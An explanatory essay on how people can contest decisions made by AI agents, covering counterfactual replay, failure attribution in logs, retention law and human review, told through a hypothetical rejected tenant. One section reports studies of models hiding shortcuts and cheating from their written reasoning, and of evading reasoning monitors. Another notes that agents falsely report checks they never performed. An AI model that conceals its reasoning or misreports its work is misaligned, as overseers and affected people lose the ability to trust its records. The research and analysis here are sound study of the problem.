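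Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez ran the method on the records of 15,992 patients treated for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to the model, a different sequence of treatments would have improved the outcome by a median of 5%, and by at least 15% for 176 patients, about 1% of the total. They suggest that experts look at those 176 cases. A benefits office could likewise use the method to pick out old decisions worth reopening, without treating the result as proof that any of them was wrong.

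### Looking back and planning ahead

Other research on "sequential" counterfactuals plans what the affected person should do next. Naumann and Ntoutsi's *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021) looks for the easiest order in which someone can change her circumstances. In its example, a person who wants a higher salary can get a degree, move to the United States and become a developer. Getting the degree first and changing jobs last takes 22.5 units of effort. Moving first and getting the degree last takes 27.5, because changing jobs is harder without a degree and she pays American tuition fees.

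Xuan and colleagues, whose plans allow for imperfect execution, make the same distinction between their forward-looking work and the backward-looking work of Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez. In Mara's case, a forward-looking method would plan how she could earn another €500 a month, while a backward-looking one would change the label.

### What a language model changes

The therapy model had five states and eleven actions. A language-model agent's state includes all the text it has read and written, and its next action can be any message. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible messages of just ten tokens. No algorithm can fill in a table with a row for each state, so researchers have to choose a few changes and see how each affects the outcome.

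A language model's randomness is easier to describe than a patient's. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and software draws one. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) represents that draw with a Gumbel-Max model. Under this model, if the software drew token A when A had a probability of 0.6 and token B had 0.4, it would still have drawn A if the probabilities had been 0.7 and 0.3. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers the chance terms behind an existing text, then regenerates the text with a modified language model and the same chance terms.

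Suppose the model had a 35% chance of labelling Mara's payment as income, and that attaching her contract would have raised this to 90%. A fresh run with the contract gives 0.9. Looking back, the software drew "transfer", which had a probability of 0.65, so the Gumbel-Max answer is

(0.90 − 0.35) / 0.65 ≈ 0.85

The figure is lower because the method favours what actually happened. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that counterfactuals of this kind always raise the probability of the observed token. This is reasonable for a one-word label, but in an email it may preserve the wording without preserving the decision, since two emails can share their first ten words and contain different requests.

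A deployer that runs the model on its own computers could save the chance terms instead of inferring them, but it would still need to know how its software uses them. Some software lays the token probabilities end to end between 0 and 1 and picks the token whose segment contains a single random number. This method produces the same probabilities as the Gumbel-Max method but can give different counterfactuals. An engineer can look up the correct causal model for this part of the run in the code, but nobody can do that for the client's reply.

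### Replaying the agent

Replay means running the agent again from a saved point, with or without a change. It avoids the enormous table, but it requires restoring the original conditions. *Chronicle* (2026) explains that simply running an agent again rarely reproduces a failure, because the model's output varies, tools read data that has since changed, and the agent may retry a step a different number of times. The vendor may also have withdrawn the model. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, treats rerunning a prompt a month later as a new experiment.

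One solution is to feed the agent recorded answers. *Chronicle* did this with six recorded failures and reproduced each run identically 20 times without calling the model. But a fixed list of tool responses is not enough if the agent makes different requests, as Khatchadourian (2026) warns in *Replayable Financial Agents*, because the recording has no answers to them. For example, Mara's recording contains her employer's reply but nothing from her client.

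A rerun with one change can quickly diverge from the recorded run. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) made the action a web-browsing agent had chosen unavailable and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action as in the original run in only about a quarter of cases. The pages reached in the two runs had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical.

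Even a recorded answer may stop being valid when an earlier step changes. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a finished conversation and replays the user's later messages as they were, though a user who had received a different reply might have written something else. The recorded answer from Mara's employer is safer to reuse, because correcting the label on the client's payment does not change the email that the employer receives.

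Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, combine recorded and live steps. Their system restarts the agents, feeds back recorded answers up to a chosen point, makes a change there and lets the run continue live. They tested it on 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems:

| | Starting again from the beginning | Replay with the earlier steps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Same failure recurs in one run | 68% | 81% |
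| Same failure recurs in all three runs | 41% | 52% |
| Failures repaired | At most 7%, in up to three attempts | 20%, with one targeted change |

The repair figures show that a retry achieves little. They do not isolate the effect of fixing the earlier steps, because the targeted change also used evidence about what had gone wrong.

This system would give 0.72 for Mara, because it holds fixed only what came before the change, and her employer replied after it, at step 4. To get 0.8, a replay tool also has to reuse later answers wherever the agent sends the same request as before. *NovaFabric* includes an experimental mode for counterfactual replay, in which a changed model output affects the rest of the run but a changed tool result does not. The landlord could use this mode to insert the correct label, but not yet to see how the agent would handle a reply from the client.

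### Separating the repair from luck

An altered replay that ends well might have ended well without the alteration. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, deal with this by running a placebo. They restore a simulated back office to its exact state before a chosen step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. Then they do the same with the agent's original action and subtract:

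effect of the change = success rate with the new action − success rate with the original action

The placebo matters because failed runs can succeed on a second try. When they were restarted at a random step with nothing changed, 28% of the continuations succeeded. In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. With a better email at that step, all five continuations succeeded, compared with one of five with the original email, so the measured effect was 80 percentage points.

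A successful repair does not show which step was at fault. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips a policy document at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Either reading the policy at step 5 or issuing the right refund at step 40 would repair the run. Someone could likewise reverse Mara's refusal by correcting the label at step 3 or by making the agent write to her client at step 4.

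Some reported repairs do not come from a real replay. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) replaced individual steps in 1,299 failed runs and reported repairs in 555 (43%). They executed the changed run only for programming tasks, which account for 201 of those repairs. For arithmetic, web research and medical questions, they relied on a prediction of how the changed run would end.

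*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) identifies another source of confusion, which is that restarting a replay at an early step also resamples every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which resampling still changes the outcome. In the landlord's simulation, the agent approves Mara in about 35% of replays that restart at step 1, 2 or 3, because it gets another chance to label the payment correctly. It always refuses her when the replay restarts at step 4 or later, so the rule correctly picks step 3. Shah has tested the rule only on artificial cases with a known cause.

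Programming tasks suit replay because the computer can start again from a clean copy. *VERSE* (2026) replays a coding agent in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the task's original software, and counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. Mara's employer can't be reset, and replaying the email would send another real one. Shah excludes tools with side effects for this reason. The landlord has to simulate the payers, so the replay only reproduces the 0.8 it was given as an assumption.

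### The answer depends on the causal model

The main objection to all these calculations is that data alone cannot determine what would have happened under a different action, a problem that Plečko and colleagues also found in causal recourse. In Oberst and Sontag's example, which has four possible outcomes, two causal models give the same outcome probabilities for each of two actions. Yet when one action has led to outcome 2, the first model implies that the other action would certainly have led to outcome 3, while the second implies that it would certainly have led to outcome 4.

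The same problem affects the curt email. Even if the landlord tested both emails on a million clients, he would learn only that 50% answer the curt one and 80% answer the clear one. Mara's client ignored the curt email. If everyone who would answer the curt email would also answer the clear one, the chance that her client would have answered the clear one is 0.6. If people's reactions to the two emails are unrelated, the chance is 0.8. If everyone who ignores the clear email would have answered the curt one, the chance is 1.

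The Gumbel-Max model gives 0.6, the lowest of these figures, because counterfactual stability favours the outcome that occurred. For an affected person that outcome is a refusal, so the assumption favours the deployer. A deployer that reports only the Gumbel-Max figure should say so.

It could report the whole range instead. Let *p* be the response rate for the email the agent sent and *q* the rate for the better one, with *q* at least as high as *p*. After a silence, the chance that the better email would have worked lies between

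(*q* − *p*) / (1 − *p*)  and  the smaller of 1 and *q* / (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.5 and *q* = 0.8, the range is 0.6 to 1, so every model compatible with the data implies that the better email would probably have worked. With *p* = 0.7 and the same *q*, the range is about 0.33 to 1, so some compatible models imply this and others do not.

Longer processes need more elaborate methods, but the result is still a range. *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* (2021) gives a general algorithm for computing such ranges if someone supplies a diagram of what causes what. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent State Models* (2022), the whole range for one patient's history was above 0.85, so the patient would very probably have survived under the alternative. For another history, the lower limit was close to zero. Assuming counterfactual stability narrowed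 the ranges but did not reduce them to a single number, which shows that the Gumbel-Max model is only one of several models that satisfy this assumption.

Ranges can also guide the search for a better sequence of actions. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) derives direct formulas for the limits on each counterfactual transition probability, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem for each one. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the estimated probabilities. It looks for the fewest changes that guarantee a chosen average result under every model that has not been ruled out. This standard is hard to meet, but an affected person could rely on such a result without first resolving a dispute about chance terms.

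Repeated replays avoid the objection because they estimate how often the agent succeeds from a given point with and without a change, which requires no assumption about how one run's luck would carry over to another. In Mara's case, the agent refuses her in every replay with the wrong label, but accepts her with the right one whenever both payers confirm. The wrong label therefore decided the outcome unless the client would have failed to confirm.

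The landlord can settle most of that remaining doubt by writing to the client now. A confirmation would show that Mara qualified all along, and would be much better evidence than an 80% probability. He needs the calculation only if the client can no longer answer, for example because it has gone out of business. In that case he should tell Mara which clients the 80% is based on, so she can argue that hers was more reliable.

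## Do logs and the agent's own reasoning show what went wrong?

The landlord has to discover that the agent never wrote to Mara's client before he can do so himself. The refusal gives him no reason to suspect this, because the agent applied the €2,500 rule correctly to the total it had. The last step also looked correct on its own in 84.1% of the failed runs by programming and computer-use agents in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026). The landlord therefore needs a record of the earlier steps and a way to find the one that went wrong.

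### What an agent's log contains

A log may list only the messages an agent produced, or it may record much more. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a collection of 220 failed runs with fuller logs. For every step, the log records which component acted, everything it received, what it produced, and the name, arguments and result of each tool call. A component is one agent in a team, or one part of a single agent, such as its planner. The collection also includes the agents' instructions and the code that connects them.

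The inputs matter because the same output can have different causes. Suppose the landlord's log records only the label the model gave Mara's €700. The model may have misread a clear entry in the bank statement, or the vendor's instructions may have told it to treat every round monthly sum as a transfer. In the second case, the model followed its instructions and other tenants have the same problem. Chen, Wang and colleagues examined 184 failed runs from an older collection that kept only outputs, and judged that developers could not reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them. When they removed the inputs and system details from their own logs, one automated method traced 17% of failures to the right step, down from 30%.

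Even a full log has no entry for the email that Mara's agent never wrote, and it doesn't record the language model's internal computation.

The software around agents can also act in ways that the agents' messages don't reveal. Wang and colleagues scanned 58 failed runs of a multi-agent system called Magentic-One. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter had rejected a request and crashed the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those, a script then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human annotators had blamed 21 of these 25 failures on agents other than the coordinator, mostly the one that browsed the web. If a benefits office had sent such an answer as a refusal, the claimant would be asking for an agent's reasons for a decision that no agent had made.

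### What deployers must keep

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*. Under Article 26(6), deployers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Both duties start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

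Article 12 is mainly meant to help providers, deployers and regulators spot risks and monitor how a system performs. It requires specific log contents only for certain biometric identification systems. A deployer could therefore satisfy it with a log that shows when the agent ran and whether it crashed, but not how it labelled a particular payment.

Six months would have been long enough for the Austrian energy customer, who got his credit score corrected within about three, but not for CK, who was still in court more than five years after she had won. Mara might not learn of the entry in the tenant database until another landlord refuses her a year later, and by then the first landlord may have deleted the log that would show the entry was wrong.

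The GDPR sets no fixed period for keeping data. It requires the landlord to be able to show that he complied, but also to delete personal data he no longer needs. A log full of rejected applicants' bank transactions is itself a privacy risk. If Mara needs the data for a legal claim, Article 18 lets her demand that he keep it, but she has to ask before he deletes it.

Colorado requires deployers to keep records for longer, at least three years after a consequential decision, according to Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026). Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* describes the duty as covering records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", which need not include every step of a run. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law, so an applicant whose records have disappeared cannot sue under it. When the governor signed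 the law in May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay its start.

American credit law comes closer to what an applicant needs. Regulation B generally requires a lender to keep a consumer's application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months after notifying the consumer of the decision. In a case like Mara's, those records would include the bank statement, but there would be no record of the enquiry the agent failed to make.

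### The search for the decisive step

Suppose the landlord has kept a full log. Finding the step or component that caused a bad outcome is called failure attribution. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) made this a research field and assembled the 184 runs just mentioned into a dataset called Who&When. An attribution method takes a log as input and must identify the agent responsible and the decisive step.

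Their definition of a decisive step is a counterfactual. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Replace a mistaken action at step *t* with a correct one, keep everything before it, and adjust everything after it so that it is correct too. Call the altered run τ⁽ᵗ⁾. The mistake at *t* is decisive if

*Z*(τ) = 1  and  *Z*(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = 0

If several mistakes pass this test, the earliest one counts.

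Three experts applied the definition by reading the logs. They divided the runs among themselves and marked the labels they were unsure of, which made up 15% to 30% of each expert's labels. They discussed the uncertain cases until they all agreed, then checked one another's work. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run. The best automated results were 53.5% accuracy in identifying the agent responsible for the failure and only 14.2% in identifying the step.

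Those runs were short by current standards. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. Half of them continued for at least 48 steps after the decisive one. In one run, an agent planning a trip mistook the nightly room price for the total cost of two nights. Later checks corrected a different sum in the budget but not the lodging cost.

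Their own method first summarises the log in segments and picks out suspicious steps. It then checks the original text of those steps to determine whether each one introduced the error or followed an earlier instruction that already contained it. With the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the method found the exact step that introduced the error in 24.1% of runs, compared with 13.2% for the best of five older methods. On a sample of 200 runs, switching from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-5.6 Sol raised the figure only from 27% to 30%.

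| Dataset | Failed runs | Average steps | Best result for the component | Best result for the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When (2025) | 184 | 22 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant (2026) | 220 | Not stated | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench (2026) | 1,140 | 156 | 51.1% | 24.1% |

The rows are not directly comparable because the models and definitions differ. The TraceElephant result also comes from a method that had access to the task's correct answer and could rerun the system to test possible causes of the failure. Results on short runs have improved. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the five older methods found the right step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs.

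Naming the component is easier partly because there are fewer to choose from. In LongRCA Bench, always blaming the component most often at fault in that type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, not far below the best method's 51.1%. Knowing the component also does little to help Mara. If the landlord tells her that the fault lay with the part that reads bank statements, the vendor knows where to look, but she still doesn't know which payment to dispute. Even "step 3" is too coarse for her, because the agent labelled 212 items at that step.

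A method that picks the wrong step three times out of four can still save the landlord time. A random guess among 156 steps would be right about 0.6% of the time. If the method picks item 147, he can check it against the bank statement in a minute, and checking a harmless step would waste only a minute. But he should check the method's answer before sending it to Mara as the explanation.

All three datasets also contain only runs that are known to have failed. A landlord who doesn't yet know whether a refusal was wrong may run the same method on a correct refusal, and it will identify a faulty step there too. The scores in the table don't measure how often a method would flag a step in a run where nothing went wrong.

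Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, widened the task from failures to other behaviour. Their 1,351 runs include 409 in which the agent did what the user wanted and 410 in which it declined an unsafe request. One of the two simple methods they tested, called leave-one-out, deletes one item from the log and measures how much less likely the agent's action becomes:

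score of item *i* = log P(action | whole log) − log P(action | log without *i*)

The score is averaged over the words and word-pieces that make up the action. Leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 54% of runs. For unsafe actions, it did so in 85% of cases when the cause came immediately before the action and in 37% when anything came between them. Most of the runs are short, with averages of between 7 and 22 items. Language models helped produce the labels.

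Mara's case shows why distance is a problem for this method. If we delete the label on her €700 but leave the later total of €2,000 in the log, the agent is just as likely to refuse her, so the label scores about zero. The total scores highly because the agent compares it with the rule. The method would identify the total as what the agent relied on at the end, but miss the error that made the total wrong.

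### When experts disagree about the cause

All these scores measure agreement with human labels, but people often label the same run differently. Zhang, Feng and colleagues had more than one person label each run in part of LongRCA Bench. Two annotators chose exactly the same step in 40.3% of pairs, and chose steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. An automated method that agreed with people as often as they agree with one another would therefore score about 40%, which makes 24% look less poor.

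*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Tanjim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several valid causes. Three experts marked every step they thought contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. In one example, an analyst blames an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start. The paper concludes that language models are better at identifying the causes of failure than earlier tests suggested, because those tests accepted only one answer.

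This is partly right. An expert who expects a web search first and one who doesn't are applying different standards, and a log can't be used to decide which is better. But these experts worked independently and could mark as many steps as they liked, so the figures also include oversights and disagreements about minor steps. The Who&When experts agreed after talking, which suggests that some disagreements come from reading a long log alone. A benefits office that relies on one employee's reading of a run should expect that a second employee would find something different.

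### Decisive steps and wrongful steps

Part of the disagreement is about who should have prevented the failure, and it remains even when the facts are settled. Suppose the vendor adds a second agent to Mara's landlord's system to compare the payment labels with the application form. It reads that Mara freelances, sees the €700 labelled as a transfer, and approves the label anyway. Under the rules of Who&When and LongRCA Bench, the decisive step is the original label. TraceElephant defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. Under that rule it is the failed check, because the run could still be saved until the agent responsible for checking missed the error.

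Read literally, the definition in Who&When can also label a harmless mistake as the decisive error. Suppose the agent had misspelled Mara's street at step 1, with no effect on anything. If the spelling and everything after it were corrected, the agent would accept her. Because the misspelling came first, it would count as the decisive error. Sensible annotators would not choose it, but the definition allows it. Zhang, Feng and colleagues avoid this by requiring that the error be relevant to the failure and still unrepaired at the end.

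A step can also change the outcome without being wrong. If Mara had attached her contract, the agent might have labelled the payment correctly, but nobody had asked her for one. A landlord who wrote that she was refused because she "did not provide evidence of freelance income" would be naming a true cause but blaming the wrong person. Deciding which of the steps that changed the outcome were wrongful requires a standard for what each party should have done, such as the vendor's instructions, the landlord's rule or the law.

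Several errors can also be decisive together. Suppose that, besides mislabelling the €700, the agent misread the landlord's minimum as €2,800. If the client would have confirmed the payment, the possible corrections lead to these results:

- With only the label corrected, Mara has €2,700 against €2,800 and the agent refuses her.
- With only the minimum corrected, she has €2,000 against €2,500 and the agent refuses her.
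- With both corrected, she has €2,700 against €2,500 and the agent accepts her.

A search that corrects one error at a time and leaves the rest of the run alone would find no decisive step here. This may be common. Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. One can test corrections in pairs, but the number of pairs grows quickly, from 28 in a run of eight steps to 12,090 in a run of 156.

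Mara does not need to settle which error mattered more, because both entries are false and the landlord is responsible for both. The question matters more to the landlord and the vendor, who may argue over which of them should pay, and to other applicants, who may have been harmed by only one of the errors.

### Can the agent's reasoning serve as its reasons?

Many language models write out reasoning before they act, and a deployer may be able to save it. Next to Mara's €700, the log might contain "regular round amount on the first of the month, probably from the applicant's savings". The landlord could copy this into his letter. But the GDPR requires him to explain what was actually applied to her data, so he would be relying on the text to be a true account of what produced the label, which researchers call "faithful" reasoning.

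One way to test whether a model's reasoning shows what shaped its answer is to influence the model and see whether it mentions the influence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a particular answer. When the models switched to the hinted answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average, so detail is not evidence that an explanation is faithful.

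Models can also give unfaithful reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then whether the second was larger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and argued plausibly for each. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did well here but badly in the hint test, partly because contradicting oneself is a much cruder fault than failing to mention a hint.

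The evidence closest to decisions about people comes from hiring. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models choose candidates for interview. Once the instructions included realistic details about the company, interview rates differed by up to 12% by race or gender, in favour of Black and female candidates. Models could also infer these characteristics from clues such as a candidate's college. The bias did not appear in the models' written reasoning, so a rejected candidate could not have found it by reading that reasoning.

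These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more or less candid, partly because training can affect candour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) had reported a similar result. A model penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks learned to hide its intent and often kept cheating.

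A vendor could make the same mistake with good intentions. Suppose it wants its tenant-screening agent to ignore nationality, and penalises the agent in training whenever nationality appears in its reasoning. The agent may learn to stop mentioning nationality while its decisions still depend on it. The logs would then look better, and a rejected applicant would find it harder to prove discrimination.

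Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes reasoning that a model needs in order to reach its answer from reasoning that merely accompanies it. If a task is too hard to do without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to contain much of the reasoning behind the answer. An agent that plans a long enquiry into someone's income probably needs its notes. It can easily label a single bank payment without them, so the sentence beside Mara's €700 deserves less trust.

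Reading the model's internal activity might one day avoid the problem. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that tools that translate internal activity into text were proving more practical. Anthropic already bases monitors in its production systems on these tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A deployer should be at least as cautious about telling an applicant that such a translation shows why she was refused. Many deployers could not use these tools anyway, because they use the model through a provider's service that gives them no access to the model's internals.

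A simpler test is to change the suspected influence and run the step again. Suppose Mara's client has a foreign surname, and she suspects that this affected the label. The vendor can change only the surname in the bank entry and repeat the labelling 200 times with each version, without sending anyone an email. If the model chooses "transfer" in 65% of runs with the real name and 25% with a common local one, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of

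√(0.65 × 0.35 / 200 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 200) ≈ 0.046

or about 5 points. The surname clearly affected the label, whatever the model wrote about round amounts. The weakness of this test is that somebody has to suspect the surname first.

### The evidence used and the rule applied

To challenge a decision, a person often needs only the evidence the agent used and the rule it applied, and the agent's tool records can supply both. Mara, for example, may not need to know why the model chose the wrong label. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of research on tracing evidence through agents' runs, treats such tool records as a foundation for holding agents accountable.

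In Mara's case, the landlord would find the following:

- The bank's data contain a payment of €700 from her client on the first of every month.
- The agent's table of payments classes it as a transfer between her own accounts.
- The mail server sent one request for confirmation, to her employer.
- The final calculation compares €2,000 with €2,500.

The first two records contradict each other, since the money came from someone else's account. The third shows that nobody asked the client. These records are enough to reopen the case, whether the round amount, the surname or something nobody can describe misled the model. They don't prove that Mara qualifies, because the client still has to confirm the payment.

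The landlord should prefer the mail server's record to the agent's own account of what it did. Wang and colleagues found that agents sometimes report checks they never performed. If Mara's agent had written "all payers contacted" in its summary, the server's list of sent messages would have shown this was false.

Tool records can show that an agent opened a document, but not that it took the contents into account. Suppose an agent assessing a disability claim loads a 40-page medical report and overlooks the one page that supports the claimant. The log would look the same if the agent had read that page carefully. The claimant can still point to the page and demand that an official explain why it doesn't change the result, without having to prove that the agent overlooked it.

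This approach works less well when there is no definite rule. An agent that ranks job applicants by overall suitability may log every CV it opened, and a rejected candidate could confirm that every fact about her was correct but still not know why she came ninth. If the ranking depended on her age or the college she attended, her file and the agent's reasoning may not show it. To find out, someone has to compare many candidates' results or rerun the ranking with one detail changed, and usually only the deployer or a regulator can do that.

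It is also less reliable when the agent failed to look for something. Mara can spot the missing enquiry because she knows who pays her. Another applicant may have a former landlord who would have praised her if the agent had phoned him, but the records won't show that. She can notice the gap only if the deployer gives her the list of people the agent contacted and she thinks of someone who should have been on it.

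## Does human review correct wrong decisions?

Suppose Mara learns that the landlord left out her €700 and writes back with her client's name. Several laws give her a right to have a person reopen the file, but this review corrects a mistake only if she asks for it and the reviewer checks more than the agent's total.

### What the reviewer has to do

Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives people the right to obtain human intervention and contest an automated decision when the deployer bases it on a contract or on consent. If a statute authorises the decision, as with many benefits decisions, that statute must contain suitable safeguards. The GDPR doesn't describe the reviewer, but under the EU authorities' guidelines, the reviewer should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds. The deployer normally has a month to respond.

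Erskine-Fox points out in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the UK's new articles cover only decisions taken since 5 February 2026. The articles require deployers to give people information about the decision and to let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Under draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the human reviewer must be able to change the decision. The reviewer should also have the original facts that the system used and consider any new evidence from the affected person. Spot checks don't count as human intervention because the affected person doesn't initiate them. The guidance will inform a statutory code of practice, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026).

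Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* puts more of the standard into the law itself. It defines "meaningful human review" as review by a trained person who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not "default to the system output". The primary evidence on Mara's file is her bank statement, so a reviewer who reread only the agent's summary would not meet this definition. The law also lets people correct factual errors, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Whether the €700 came from Mara's own account is a question of fact, so she has the better argument for correcting its label, though a landlord might call the label an evaluation.

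In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law proposed its *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026). Under the proposal, the reviewer should, whenever feasible, be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. The reviewer must first work out what kind of review could change the outcome. If the system malfunctioned, the deployer may correct it and run it again. If it lacked important information, the reviewer will probably need to consider evidence from the affected person.

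Two of the draft's examples show how much depends on that first choice. In one, a shop's software refuses a customer a store card. The reviewer checks that the software worked properly and that the customer's credit score is below the threshold, then confirms the refusal without looking further. A reviewer who treated Mara's file this way would check only that €2,000 is less than €2,500. In the other, a tenant shows that her landlord's records omit investigations that cleared her of breaking her rental agreement, and the reviewer has to consider her proof. Mara needs the second kind of review, and her best chance of getting it is to say exactly what is missing.

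In Colorado, deployers have to offer review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The August draft lists seven factors for judging this, including the deployer's size, the cost of the review and whether the harm is reversible. The deployer has to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The draft presumes that review is reasonable after a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need, such as the loss of a lease, but not after the refusal of a store card.

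The department issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that the draft's review rule is still too prescriptive. Crenshaw argues that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision. This reading leaves out the duties that would help Mara most, which are to consider primary evidence and not to default to the system's output. Crenshaw's complaint about timing is stronger, because businesses will see the final rules only shortly before they take effect on 1 January 2027.

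Colorado leaves enforcement to its Attorney General. Until 2030, the Attorney General must generally give a business 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed, according to Constangy.

California businesses must either let people opt out of an automated decision or let them appeal to a human who can overturn it, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). They don't have to offer either option for a tool that only assesses how well someone would perform in a job or on a course, provided that the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Colorado offers review but no opt-out, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

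A Californian business will often find it cheaper to offer appeals than opt-outs. Suppose 1,000 people apply and the software refuses 400. If 5% of all applicants opt out, staff must handle 50 applications from the beginning. If 5% of the 400 appeal, staff must review only 20 refusals.

### Few appeals, many successes

Some of the best figures on appeals come from American health insurance. The research organisation KFF studied Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded cover, mainly to older people. In 2023 these insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those they reconsidered. In plans sold through the federal marketplace HealthCare.gov, people appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims that year, and insurers reversed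 44% of the refusals that were appealed. These figures cover decisions by people as well as software.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media platforms must handle complaints about content moderation and may not decide them by automated means alone. According to the European Commission, users had challenged about 165 million moderation decisions by early 2026, and platforms had reversed about 30% of them. Platforms report billions of decisions a year to the Commission's public database, so users challenge only a small share. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025.

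It is tempting to read these percentages as error rates. Suppose a benefits office refuses 1,000 claims, 100 people appeal, and reviewers overturn 80 of those refusals. Assume that the reviewers are always right. Then 80 refusals were wrong and 20 were right, and the other 900 are unknown. If a share *e* of those 900 was also wrong, then

wrong refusals = 80 + 900*e*

If everyone with a good case appealed, *e* is 0 and the total is 80. If 5% of the other 900 decisions were wrong, the total is 125, and if all 900 were wrong, it is 980. The 80% success rate is compatible with all of these totals because the people who appeal are not a random sample. People with strong evidence or a lawyer are more likely to appeal.

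A class action filed in 2023 against the insurer UnitedHealth alleged that an algorithm used in decisions about older patients' care had a 90% error rate, because appeals reversed about nine in ten of the contested refusals. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2% of patients appeal, so the reversal rate doesn't establish the error rate for all refusals. On those figures, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals. The other 9,980 would go unreviewed, and the number of wrong refusals could be anything from 18 to 9,998. UnitedHealth denies using the tool to make coverage decisions.

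The benefits office could learn much more by reviewing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed. Suppose it checks 100 of the 900 and finds nine mistakes. The estimated error rate is 9%, with a standard error of

√(0.09 × 0.91 / 100) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. Two standard errors either side give a range of roughly 3% to 15%, which is about 30 to 130 people. Adding the 80 successful appeals puts the total between about 110 and 210, a far narrower range than 80 to 980.

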